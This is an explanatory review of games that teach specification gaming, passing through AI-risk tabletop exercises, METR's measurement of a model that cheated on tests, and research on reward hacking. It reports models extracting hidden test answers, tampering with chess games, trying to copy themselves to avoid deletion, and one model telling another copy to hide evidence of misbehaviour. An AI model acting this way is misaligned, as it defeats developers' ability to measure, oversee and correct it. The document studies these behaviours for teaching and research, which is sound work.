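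| What the AI does | Smiles and laughs a day (proxy) | Worth to the residents (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Music and games by day, sleep at night | 960 | 10 |
| The same, but everyone stays up four hours longer | 1,120 | 3 |
| The same again, with false news of visitors | 1,520 | −5 |

The scoring rule also explains why the AI might become interested in the world outside the home. It counts any human's happiness, and the home has only 20 residents. A joke that reached a million people and made one in a hundred of them smile would earn 10,000 points, more than six days' work among the residents. An AI earns nothing while it is switched off, so the players have a reason to want it left on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

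The AI also has no reason to do some good things. A widow who talks about her late husband may cry and be glad that she did, but the conversation scores nothing, and the AI would score more by changing the subject. Suppose the managers notice that the residents are miserable and subtract 10 points whenever someone cries. This would make matters worse, as a repair can in the dish-washing game. An hour's visit from a daughter that brings eight smiles and ends in tears would now score −2, compared with 3 for an hour of cards, so the AI would have a reason to discourage visits.

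The scenario assigns the four parts in an unusual way. It sets the goal, the players pursue it, and the game master both keeps the score and speaks for the nurses and residents, who can say during play what was really wanted. For example, an exhausted man can ask to go to bed on the AI's highest-scoring night so far. With a sealed card, as in the suggested version of *Jumpy*, players learn what was really wanted only in the debrief.

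### Values chosen by dice

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The group also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out* (Goldman, 2025) reports on a five-hour session with twelve people, in which each half-hour round represented a few months. The characters included the American president, the Chinese government, NATO, the leading Western AI company and the press. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI.

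In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts that his first task was to roll dice to find out what his character valued. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation before the good of humanity if it had to choose. Adler got this preference from the dice, whereas the players in the nursing home could have worked out a similar one from their score.

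A useful check on any such game is to ask the players afterwards which words in the AI's task they would change. Players of "A Game Called Reality" can name "expressions" and debate whether a better word exists. The players at Adler's table had no wording to correct, because nobody had given his character a badly specified task.

According to Adler, the exercise's organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. If that is true, the values of the first very powerful systems are partly a matter of luck, which the dice represent. Kokotajlo had used chance in the same way in a second game idea, a version of the video game StarCraft in which a player can summon a more skilled player to help. The newcomer may secretly be playing against everyone, and the summoner can only reduce the odds of this by building research centres beforehand. In another session of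 the AI 2027 exercise, one of the AI's goals was to follow its developer's written specification, which brings the game closer to specification gaming, though the AI also had other goals.

Adler's lessons from the afternoon were mostly about containing an AI whose values are already wrong. A second player joined unexpectedly as a rogue AI held by China, and Adler came to think that a struggle among AIs might be a bigger problem than one between AIs and people. He told Goldman that people should monitor the messages AI agents send one another. He also recommended controls like those that companies use against untrustworthy employees. This advice is sensible whatever made the AI misaligned, so it gives little help to someone trying to write a better reward.

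### Governments and companies in a race

A reader of Kokotajlo's sketch pointed him to a role-play by Shahar Avin and others about the years leading up to very advanced AI. The role-play became Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Usually eight to twelve players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others are doing. The facilitator then decides what happens, using figures for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

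None of these teams plays the AI. When a team builds a very advanced system, the facilitator decides how safe it is, and facilitators have done this in slightly different ways. The players can agree to slow down or work on safety, but they do not write a reward function or try to score well under one. The game teaches about the pressures on people who build AI. These pressures could lead a company to use a reward it has not checked, but the game does not show what the AI would then do.

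Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped to design the game, ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Notes existed for 17 of the sessions. To collect what the three had learned, a fourth author, who had not run the sessions, gave each of them the notes from their own games. Each then independently listed the recurring storylines, the points that policymakers most needed to hear, and how his own views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups together.

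The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) reports that companies in the games generally raced one another, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Alliances tended to follow national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in game after game. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which they found difficult and usually managed only when governments stepped in. The facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

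Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed the game, judged its events and wrote the paper. They also built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so their finding that governments usually act too late partly reflects the rules. The participants came largely from circles already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of the field. This probably made their decisions better informed, but it also means that many of them had heard the argument against racing before playing. The findings are best treated as the considered impressions of three people who have watched many games.

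If a government judges companies by their safety assurances, it is using those assurances as a proxy for safe systems, and a company can improve its assurances without improving its systems. The facilitators saw teams do roughly this, and the pattern could start a discussion of proxies.

### The view from inside the score

Playing the AI mainly helps players understand why it would do something harmful, which is hard to learn from opposing one. The player who suggested keeping the nursing home's residents awake knows that she was looking for hours in which the AI earned nothing, while someone who only hears about it will probably think the AI is cruel. A commenter on Kokotajlo's sketch had run a Dungeons & Dragons campaign in which the characters had to stop a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. It made paperclip golems, which made more paperclips.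 The commenter found the campaign useful for introducing the idea, though maybe not the best preparation for the real world. Its players were fighting the AI, so they had little reason to ask why making more paperclips would seem sensible.

Players, however, know what the managers of the home want, even where the scoring rule leaves it out. They also find their tricks through discussion, whereas the boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon by trial and error. Players may also struggle to stay in a role far from their own views. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American participants were not good at switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. An AI whose only goal is a high count of smiles is much further from anyone's experience, and players who can't imagine what it would do are likely to fall back on the ambitious machines of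 films.

Another commenter on the sketch warned that role-playing games tend to follow a human-like story and whatever is fun, rather than what is likely. The Treacherous Turn is open to this objection. Players are expected to scheme, and the makers say that the starter scenario rewards risks and outlandish plans. But the highest-scoring move can be dull. A recording of a laugh is arguably an expression of human happiness, so a loudspeaker that played one every second would earn 86,400 points a day without anybody in the home being happy. This is the scenario's closest parallel to the boat circling in the lagoon. Allowing it would end the game after ten minutes, so a game master has good reason to rule that recordings do not count, and the players return to more exciting plans.

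Some readers had the opposite worry, that the game would be too earnest. After the announcement, one reader reported that someone in a local chat group disliked seeing the game's usefulness for AI safety put ahead of fun. The reader had felt the same and thought of bad political art, but then found the beginning of the rulebook more appealing. Someone replied on the makers' behalf that the game was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun", because it would be useless otherwise, and that the realism added to the fun. This claim about realism is believable for people who enjoy role-playing games, since a world that reacts consistently is more satisfying to plot against. Realism does not help a game master with the loudspeaker, however, because the realistic move there spoils the game.

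All these exercises depend heavily on the game master. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer, criticises The Endgame, a role-play for about 40 people that D. Scott Phoenix ran in Berkeley. A team of three played "The AI", but some playtesters were unsure whether this meant a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. Teams also had no fixed limit on what they could do in a turn, so players had to guess what the game master would allow. A commenter who had also played the AI 2027 exercise wished both games could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on a busy game master's quick decisions. The commenter thought an hour and a half of The Endgame had perhaps taught as much as more than six hours of the AI 2027 exercise.

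When the game master decides whether a plan works, players have a reason to choose plans that will amuse or convince the game master, much as players of the AI Safety Game have a reason to please the voters. "A Game Called Reality" can limit this better than the other exercises because its plans earn points. Before play, the game master can write down what counts as an expression of happiness. Before each action, the players can estimate how many points each plan would earn. If they then choose to seize the local television station when keeping the residents up past midnight would earn more, the group can discuss in the debrief which plan the AI would have picked.

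## How the games differ from specification gaming in real AI systems

The players who kept the nursing home residents awake were trying to raise a score, found a trick within minutes and soon heard from the residents what harm it did. AI systems of 2025 and 2026 also exploit their scores, but training can lead them to a trick nobody was looking for, their specifications are more complicated, and the people in charge may not notice the exploit. A teacher can reduce some of these differences by changing the games and others by adding a real program to the exercise.

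### A model that its testers could not measure

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates it by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day.

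METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some runs, it extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task. Its time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted those runs.

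| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose the model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR discards the six runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The way METR counts cheating can therefore put the task beyond the model's time horizon, exactly on it or well inside it.

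METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR reports that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could change with different wording.

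### Practice with harmless tricks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied what happens to a model after it has practised reward hacking. Their 2025 dataset, School of Reward Hacks, contains 1,073 short exchanges on 35 kinds of harmless task. In each, a user asks for something, such as an email or a readable summary, and explains how it will be judged, for example by looking for polite phrases or short sentences. The reply does well by that measure but is otherwise poor. Many of these exchanges would fit on a card in a classroom game.

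The team trained four models to imitate the replies, and the models then exploited measures that were new to them. They tended to choose graders who were likely to overlook a bad answer, and when asked to write reward functions, they wrote ones that gave the maximum score. In a chess test, a trained model tried to tamper with the game 94 per cent of the time. It was not very good at this, and its success rate when told to cheat fell from 27 to 8 per cent.

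One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers unrelated to the tasks. For example, it described plans for a dictatorship, and in some tests it tried to copy itself to avoid deletion. Such answers were generally rarer than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, and training on coding tasks alone did not produce them. The tabletop games have no equivalent, because hiding dirty dishes in one round does not change a player's character in the next. Taylor and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary because their tasks were easier than those that models exploit in practice and they did not use reinforcement learning.

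### Searching for a trick and stumbling on one

In most of the games, players deliberately look for a loophole and try a few ideas. In Barcelona, these were mostly ways of hiding dirt. A program in training can exploit a loophole without looking for one, because it learns to repeat whatever scores well.

Suppose a trick turns up by chance once in 1,000 attempts. A group that makes 20 random attempts has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. A program that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find it, and becomes more likely to repeat it each time it does. People can reason their way to sensible tricks much faster, but they may never find one that makes no sense to them.

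This difference is smaller for language models that work on a task in many steps, since they can also search deliberately. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that, for such models, the proxy score rose without any real gain in 73.8 per cent of evaluations on one set of programming tasks and 46.8 per cent on another. The gap between proxy and real results widened as the models were allowed more steps, so a two-round game may end before the gap is at its widest.

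Games played with cards and paper can also produce a trick that nobody looked for. Gardner's matchbox machine for Hexapawn could do this if it were given a worse reward. Suppose pupils want the machine to win. Because captures usually help, they add a bead for every move that captures a pawn, and they never remove beads. A pupil opens with her middle pawn, the machine takes it with a side pawn, and she recaptures with her own pawn on that side. The machine now has two legal moves. If it advances its other side pawn, the pupil can't move and the machine wins. If it captures again, it earns another bead, but the pupil recaptures and the machine loses because it can't move.

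The box for this position starts with one bead for each of the two moves. Only the losing capture earns more beads, one each time the machine plays it, so after ten captures the machine has an 11 in 12 chance of choosing it again. The machine has learned to take two pawns and lose instead of taking one and winning, although neither the pupils nor the machine searched for a loophole.

### Knowing what the designer wanted

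A player who hides dirty dishes knows that the owner wants clean ones, but the AI agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no such knowledge. Genie games are even more misleading because they add malice. The players are more like recent language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that cheated on METR's tasks showed awareness that users did not intend this, and disavowed cheating when asked. These answers show that the models could recognise the intended goal, but not what role that knowledge played while they were cheating. A model may be able to state the goal when asked without having considered it during the task.

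Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes giving models contrasting beliefs about which coding style the grader rewards, such as single or double quotation marks, and comparing the code they wrote. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had become a reward hacker changed its style a great deal on every feature tested, while the original changed much less. Training therefore seems to affect how far a system acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. What the grader rewards may still differ from what the designer wanted.

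Clear instructions are not enough to stop a model from cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, including versions that had first received "character training" based on rules or values. The models then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Tests on ImpossibleBench and School of Reward Hacks showed that character training had not prevented reward hacking.

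A teacher can make an unplugged version of the impossible task by telling players to draw a red square while a checker, following a hidden card, accepts only blue ones. A player who switches to blue after a few rejections passes by abandoning the instruction, while one who reports the contradiction does what a sensible designer would want. A second group could get no instruction and hear only the checker's verdicts. These players will also arrive at blue, but without disobeying anyone, much like the boat. Comparing the two groups lets the class discuss what difference it makes to know the goal, without having to decide what goes on inside a language model.

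### Scores that nobody can read

The reward in the dish-washing game can be stated in one sentence. Developers score current AI systems with automated tests, ratings from people, and learned reward models, which are programs trained to predict those ratings. Taylor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3-mini learned during training to change a program's tests instead of fixing its bugs, and that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that had come to favor pleasing users over accuracy.

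When a game's reward is a single sentence, pupils can calculate both the score and the true value of a plan and see exactly where the two differ. They could not do this if the reward consisted of hundreds of tests. But the simplification may lead them to think that a designer can always fix a reward by replacing the faulty word. A learned reward model has no wording to correct, and its developers may discover what it rewards only by watching what scores well.

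A class can get some idea of this by letting one pupil act as the reward model. She studies 20 drawings with the marks that her classmates gave them, then marks new drawings alone. If the highest-marked drawings happened to be the most colourful, she may give a colourful scribble a high mark. Pupils who see only her marks will probably start to produce colourful scribbles, even though no written rule rewards colour and she may not be able to say what rule she is following.

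### Exploits that nobody notices

Players in the dish-washing game must announce their exploit, so the developers learn of it immediately. METR, by contrast, could count only the cheating it detected. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a test environment in which researchers can track a true reward separately from the visible score. One of its measures is the share of cheating among answers that pass the visible check.

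Suppose 60 out of 100 answers are correct, and 80 pass the check, including all the correct ones. Cheating accounts for 20 of the 80 passes, or 25 per cent. After more training, 95 answers pass but only 57 are correct, so cheating accounts for 38 of the 95 passes, or 40 per cent. A developer who can see only the number of passes would report an improvement from 80 to 95.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model's cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training pressures a model to conceal its intentions. By the same reasoning, a later model that appears to cheat much less could be worrying, since it may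 only have become better at evading detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

The dish-washing game can include this uncertainty if the robot's side writes its action down secretly. Each round, the developers see the score and inspect one of the ten dishes at random. If the robot hides three dirty dishes every round, one inspection has a 30 per cent chance of finding dirt and three have a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³), so about a third of the time the developers would still think their reward worked. If they always inspect the top dish, the robot's side can learn to put a clean one there, and the inspections will stop finding dirt even though the kitchen is as dirty as before.

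### Programs that players try to fool

Using a real program in a game does not help with reward misspecification if the program has no reward. *Breakable Machine*, by Hilke, Pope and colleagues, describes a classroom game for pupils aged 10 to 15 that uses an image classifier, a program that labels what a picture shows. The teacher chooses a label, such as "doctor" or "bear", and pupils dress up or hold objects in front of their phone cameras to get the highest confidence score they can for that label. A projected leaderboard shows the best results. The teacher can also switch on a heat map showing which parts of the picture contributed most to the result.

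In one example, the program confidently classified an empty glass as an astronaut. All the astronauts in its training pictures wore helmets with round glass visors, which may explain the mistake. Pupils can look through these pictures for clues, so they work with a system's real weaknesses instead of ones that a teacher invented. However, the program does not learn or receive rewards during the game. The pupils are the agents, and the confidence score is their proxy. But the teacher has asked them to fool the program, so a glass with a high score is what she wanted.

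The game teaches that a confident answer may be wrong, which helps explain why proxies fail. Unlike cards, it requires pupils to have their own devices and to already know about training data and labels. Hilke and colleagues recommend using it within a longer project, but had not yet evaluated what pupils learn.

In Hack Your Grade, which Duke University's *Pushing Boundaries* (2025) lists among Brinnae Bent's teaching innovations, students also try to fool a program, in this case a chatbot that grades them. Bent told OpenAI that a student who asks the chatbot for an A might get a 75, then push again and get a 78. The chatbot's final grade counts as the grade for the assignment, so students have a real reason to care. Some kept pressing or described how hard they had worked, while others used more technical methods to change how the chatbot handled the request. Students told Bent that the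 assignment helped them think like a hacker.

The students change their messages, not a reward function, and the chatbot does not learn from a reward during the assignment. Persuading the chatbot to give an A is the assigned work, so it isn't specification gaming, even though it replaces ordinary work. A student who copied a friend's successful message would be gaming the specification, because he would get the grade without learning how the system fails. The real grade gives students a stronger motive than points in a card game, but unlike the card game's players, they can't read the scoring rule and calculate which plan is best.

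### Programs that players train

Other tools let pupils influence how an agent learns and watch the result. *TrainYourSnakeAI* (Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which middle school pupils set the parameters of a reinforcement learning program that learns to play the video game Snake. The snake grows when it eats and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. In a trial with 71 pupils, 30 of the 50 who were new to reinforcement learning could describe it adequately afterwards. This is encouraging, but a pupil who can describe reinforcement learning well may still be unable to spot a bad reward.

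Snake could teach that too if pupils altered its reward. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) uses a reward function with 10 points for eating an apple, 1 for a move towards it, −1 for a move away and −100 for dying. Suppose a pupil removes the −1 because it seems too harsh. A snake that goes straight for apples six moves apart earns 5 points on the way to each one and 10 for eating it. If it dies after 25 apples, it scores 25 × 15 − 100 = 275 points. A short snake can instead circle a two-by-two square, moving towards the apple twice and away from it twice on each lap. It gains 2 points a lap and never grows or dies.

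| Behaviour | Moves | Apples eaten | Score with the −1 | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat apples until it crashes | 150 | 25 | 275 | 275 |
| Circle in a small square | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In principle, this is the same exploit as in CoastRunners, but a real program might not find it. If the software ended each run after 500 moves, circling would earn only 250 points. Even in longer runs, a program that gives little weight to distant rewards would collect the apples instead, because they earn 2.5 points a move, compared with 0.5 for circling. Pupils who train an agent can discover such conditions, which a card game would leave out, but the teacher cannot count on the exploit appearing before the lesson ends.

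A more tempting bait would help. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) proposes a version of Snake with a "drug" that gives a chosen multiple of the normal reward and lengthens the snake by a chosen amount. A class could set the goal of eating as many ordinary seeds as possible, then raise the multiple until the snake goes for the drug instead, even though the extra length makes it more likely to crash.

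Time is a bigger problem with physical robots. *AlphAI* (Absalon and Deneux, 2025) describes commercial software that lets children as young as eight change a robot's reward and observe the consequences. One robot earns the most for driving forward and loses points when an obstacle blocks it. It takes 5 to 150 minutes to learn to avoid obstacles, depending on its sensors, and another robot takes two hours to learn to follow a line. A bar on the screen shows the average reward over the last minute. The bar would also rise if the robot were gaming its reward, so pupils have to watch the robot to know whether it is doing what they wanted.

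*Little Learning Machines* (Camarena, Counter and colleagues) describes a 2023 computer game that has all four parts needed to show specification gaming. Players set positive or negative rewards for events, such as collecting a crystal, and train a small robot in a practice area. They then send the robot to an island to complete a quest on its own. The player writes the reward, the robot pursues it, the software keeps score, and the quest is the intended goal.

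One quest is to collect all the crystals without stepping on any flowers. Suppose a player gives the robot 3 points for each crystal and takes away 1 for each flower it tramples. If a crystal lies behind a flower and the way round takes longer than a practice run allows, trampling the flower to get the crystal earns 2 points and leaving the crystal earns nothing. The robot learns to trample the flower, and will fail the quest if it does the same on the island. With a penalty of 4 points, the robot would leave the crystal, and the player would have to allow longer practice runs for it to learn the way round.

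The robot could also fail because the practice area had no flowers, which would be a problem with its training and not with the reward for crystals. Or its neural network, the part of the program that learns, may have stopped improving, so the player has to reset it and start again. A beginner may find these failures hard to tell apart, while a teacher using printed cards knows which failure is on the card she put down. Camarena and colleagues say that players from middle school upwards mastered the game in early tests, but these took place midway through development and the paper gives no detailed results.

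A teacher with time for only one lesson could train two agents beforehand, each with a different reward, and record the results. Pupils would read the two reward functions, predict what each agent will do, and watch the recordings to see where they were wrong.

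## How the games have been tested with players

No known study has tested whether people who play these games can recognise specification gaming afterwards. Existing studies address easier questions, mostly about games on other AI topics. Each has weaknesses in its methods that a proper test would need to avoid.

### Impressions, ratings and questions after play

The most common evidence, and the weakest, comes from people who made or ran a game, watched others play it and wrote down what they noticed. The Barcelona students did this with their six groups, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising did it with their sessions. The playtests of AI Audit showed how pupils argued, but not what they learned. Reports like these can show that people are able to play a game and enjoy it.

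A questionnaire after play can record the players' own opinions. *AI Exploratorium*, by Maljur, Novak and colleagues, describes an exhibition where pupils train image classifiers and play a card game about deepfakes, realistic pictures made by AI. Seven boys aged 12 to 14 tried it in March 2025 and answered 12 questions about how much it helped them develop their AI skills. A boy's answers depend partly on how much fun he had, and he may not be a good judge of his own learning. Observers also saw the boys get better at spotting deepfakes as they replayed the card game, but it had only 75 pictures, so the boys may have begun to remember them. A group that gets faster at finding exploits in the dish-washing game could also be relying on memory.

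Questions with right and wrong answers are better than ratings. In *Introducing AI Without Computers*, Darabipourshiraz, Bhat and Long (2025) report on 24 pupils who did unplugged activities at a five-day summer workshop, such as sorting cards that show uses of AI and playing data brokers who choose products to advertise. The pupils answered open questions afterwards, and two researchers independently marked each answer from 0 to 3. The average was 2.52 for questions that asked pupils to name AI technologies they use, and 1.39 for questions that asked what AI uses to make sense of its data.

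Pupils often find it easier to recognise something than to explain it, and a game about specification gaming may well have the same problem. However, the questions probably explain some of the gap. A pupil can give a long and thoughtful list of AI technologies, but the single word "algorithms" more or less answers the other question, on which nobody scored 3. The pupils also took no test on these topics beforehand, and many 12-year-olds can name a virtual assistant without any lesson. Darabipourshiraz and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute any particular gain to the activities, and that the workshop's other AI lessons may have influenced the answers.

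### Tests before and after play

*Shaping AI Interest in Rural Middle Schools with Unplugged Learning*, by Lim, Boulden and colleagues, describes a study that did test pupils beforehand. Their card game, Guess Whose Face, is about facial recognition. One player sits behind a barrier, lays tracing paper over a picture of a face and marks dots along its features. The others try to identify the face from the dots. Two teachers in rural North Carolina used the game with about 90 pupils, and both thought it had greatly improved their pupils' understanding. One said of the dots that "until they experienced it in the game, they did not get it".

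The test results were much less impressive. The average score on three multiple-choice questions rose from 2.01 to 2.18, or about ten more correct answers out of 180 among the 60 pupils in the analysis. Lim and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation (p = 0.09).

The teachers may still have seen something that the test missed. The pupils, all of whom were receiving lessons for gifted pupils, already got two of the three questions right before the game, so they had little room to improve. They also had too little time in a 40 to 45 minute period for all three levels of difficulty. But even a larger rise in scores would not have shown that pupils learned from the game, because the teachers presented slides about AI between the first test and the game, and there was no comparison group.

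In *AI Odyssey*, Ding and Holland (2025) tested a board game for families. Players develop AI systems by collecting data cards and upgrading their algorithms, then team up against a "rogue AI". The game does not address specification gaming. The rogue is whichever player has the second-largest collection of data when the first AI is ready, and a girl in this role protested that she had not chosen to be the bad AI.

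Nine people from three families answered the same ten questions before and after play. Together they got 65 of 90 answers right before the game and 67 after it. Two people gained two points, two lost a point and five stayed the same. Ding and Holland report an average gain of 0.19, which matches the average of the three family averages, while the average per person is 0.22. Guessing could easily produce a change of this size. On the ethics question, all four people who were right before the game were wrong after it, and two of the other five went from wrong to right.

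Ding and Holland suggest that players learn more from what they have to do than from what they read on cards. For example, a player can't put an AI to use without a sensor card, and two people corrected their answer about sensors. Ethical problems, by contrast, appear only as text on event cards. If Ding and Holland are right, a game about specification gaming should let players gain points while they damage the goal, instead of giving them a card that describes the problem. The idea is plausible, but the scores barely support it. Players also had to clean "messy" data and work through the steps of machine learning, and their answers on these two topics did not improve overall.

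The recordings of play are more informative. The one family that played twice checked the rules 51 times in the first session and 3 times in the second, while strategic discussions rose from 20 to 40. Both people who gained points belonged to this family. In another family, a father who had given up on the rules and turned towards the television called himself "the most oblivious winner". People who are still learning the rules of a complicated game have little attention left for its subject, so a test after one session may underestimate what the game can teach. But the family that played twice also played games more often than the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

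A before-and-after test can also measure something other than what a game is meant to teach. Solyst and colleagues, who made Diversity Duel, tested a second game, Secret Agent, with the same 16 girls. Four players take turns adding words to a prompt for an image generator, and one of them secretly tries to make the picture less diverse. The game is meant to teach that AI may need some bias to work and that only some biases are harmful. The number of girls who disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from seven before play to 13 afterward.

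A girl who decides that all bias is harmful will also disagree with this statement, although she has missed half of the lesson. One girl said in the later discussion that bias is harmful "in any way". The questionnaire is therefore a flawed proxy for what the designers wanted to teach. Solyst and colleagues also asked the girls to explain their answers, which is the best protection against this flaw.

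### Jumpy and its comparison group

*Jumpy*, the game with the hot chocolate and marshmallows, has the strongest evaluation of any game here that teaches about rewards. Vielsack and colleagues tested it with all 129 year-six pupils, aged 11 to 12, at an Austrian secondary school. They divided the five classes into eight groups of about 16. Over one day, every group rotated through three 80-minute workshops, one on *Jumpy* and the others on block-based programming and robotics. Three groups started with *Jumpy* and five with one of the other workshops, and the study covers only each group's first workshop.

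The pupils spent about five minutes on a questionnaire at the beginning of the workshop and again at the end. Some pupils were absent, did not consent or failed to hand in a questionnaire, and others forgot the personal code that linked their two sets of answers. This left 102 matched pairs of questionnaires, 38 from the *Jumpy* groups and 64 from the rest.

One part of the questionnaire asked pupils how well they knew nine terms, from "never heard" to "know very well". Familiarity with "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose significantly more in the *Jumpy* groups than in the others (p < 0.01 for each). If the workshop made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The other six terms, including "algorithm" and "neural network", showed no significant difference. The paper also mentions a gain for "strategy" in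 its discussion section but does not list one in its results.

The other part asked pupils how far they agreed with six statements about AI. The two sets of groups gave such different answers at the start that Vielsack and colleagues considered a statistical comparison meaningless. They do report that the *Jumpy* pupils moved towards disagreeing that machines learn the way humans do, while the others moved towards agreeing.

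The statement closest to specification gaming was that an AI that can solve a task must understand it very well. Pupils' opinions on this changed much more in the *Jumpy* groups, and the researchers concluded that lessons need to cover the differences between AI and people in more depth. This suggests, though the researchers do not say so directly, that some pupils came to agree with the statement, which the boat in CoastRunners shows to be false.

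The gains in familiarity are probably real, but they don't show that pupils understood the terms. A pupil who hears "reward function" several times in 80 minutes can honestly change her answer from "never heard" to "know a little", even if she thinks it is a prize the computer gets for good behaviour. A pupil who understood that it determines what the computer learns to do, even if nobody wanted that, could choose the same answer. The comparison groups were learning about programming and robots, so they had little reason to hear the term, and a teacher who explained it on the board might have produced the same gain. Vielsack and colleagues recommend that future studies test what pupils know.

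There is also a statistical problem. The researchers assigned pupils to workshops in groups, and pupils in a group have the same teacher, hear the same discussion and may all benefit from one classmate who works out the score. Their answers are therefore likely to be similar, so 38 pupils in three groups provide less information than 38 pupils who each learned separately. Statisticians describe this similarity with the intra-group correlation, written *ρ*, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than anyone else and 1 if they are identical. With *m* pupils in each group, the number of pupils has to be divided by

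1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The *Jumpy* pupils were in groups of about 13 on average. If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2, so the 38 pupils count as about 17. The comparison groups were about the same size.

| Assumed *ρ* | Divisor | The 38 *Jumpy* pupils count as | The 64 other pupils count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 | 64 |
| 0.02 | 1.24 | 31 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 11 | 19 |

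Nobody knows the value of *ρ* for these pupils. The researchers used a linear mixed-effects model, which can allow for groups if it includes a term for them. They report the effects of time, of the workshop and of the two combined, but do not mention a group term. If the model lacked one and *ρ* was 0.1, the margins of error should be about one and a half times as wide as calculated, and a calculated p-value of 0.01 should be about 0.08. The gains may remain statistically significant after this correction, since the calculated p-values could be far below 0.01. But with only three *Jumpy* groups, one unusually good discussion could account for much of the result.

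### Evidence from other subjects

Research on games about other subjects gives teachers some reason for optimism. *The effectiveness of intervention with board games* (Noda, Shirotsuki and Nakao, 2019) reviewed 27 studies, including 11 on knowledge, for which effect sizes ranged from 0.12 to 1.81. An effect size usually measures change in units of the normal spread of scores, so an improvement of 0.12 would move an average player past about 55 per cent of the original group, and one of 1.81 past about 96 per cent. For comparison, the knowledge gain with Guess Whose Face had an effect size of 0.17.

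It is hard to predict a new game's effect from such a wide range. The figures also compare the same players before and after play, so they can include anything else the players learned in the meantime. Sousa, Rye and colleagues (2023) add in *Playing at the school table* that the evidence for learning through games mainly concerns digital games.

Games look less impressive when researchers compare them with other teaching. *The Effectiveness of an Educational Game for Teaching Optometry Students* reports no significant difference between a board game for revising basic science and an interactive lesson, in either learning or enjoyment. In *Comparative value of a simulation by gaming and a traditional teaching method*, nursing students were more satisfied with a simulation game than with traditional teaching but did not retain more. The nursing study also cites mixed results from other research.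 Medical students who learned resuscitation from a game did no better after four months than those who took an online course, but players of a game about treating injuries made better decisions after six months than people who used traditional apps.

The participants were adults learning professional skills, and finding no significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal. Still, the results are a reason not to treat enjoyment as evidence of learning. A game about specification gaming therefore has to produce more learning than a teacher who spends the same 45 minutes telling the story of the boat and discussing it.

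### What the debrief adds

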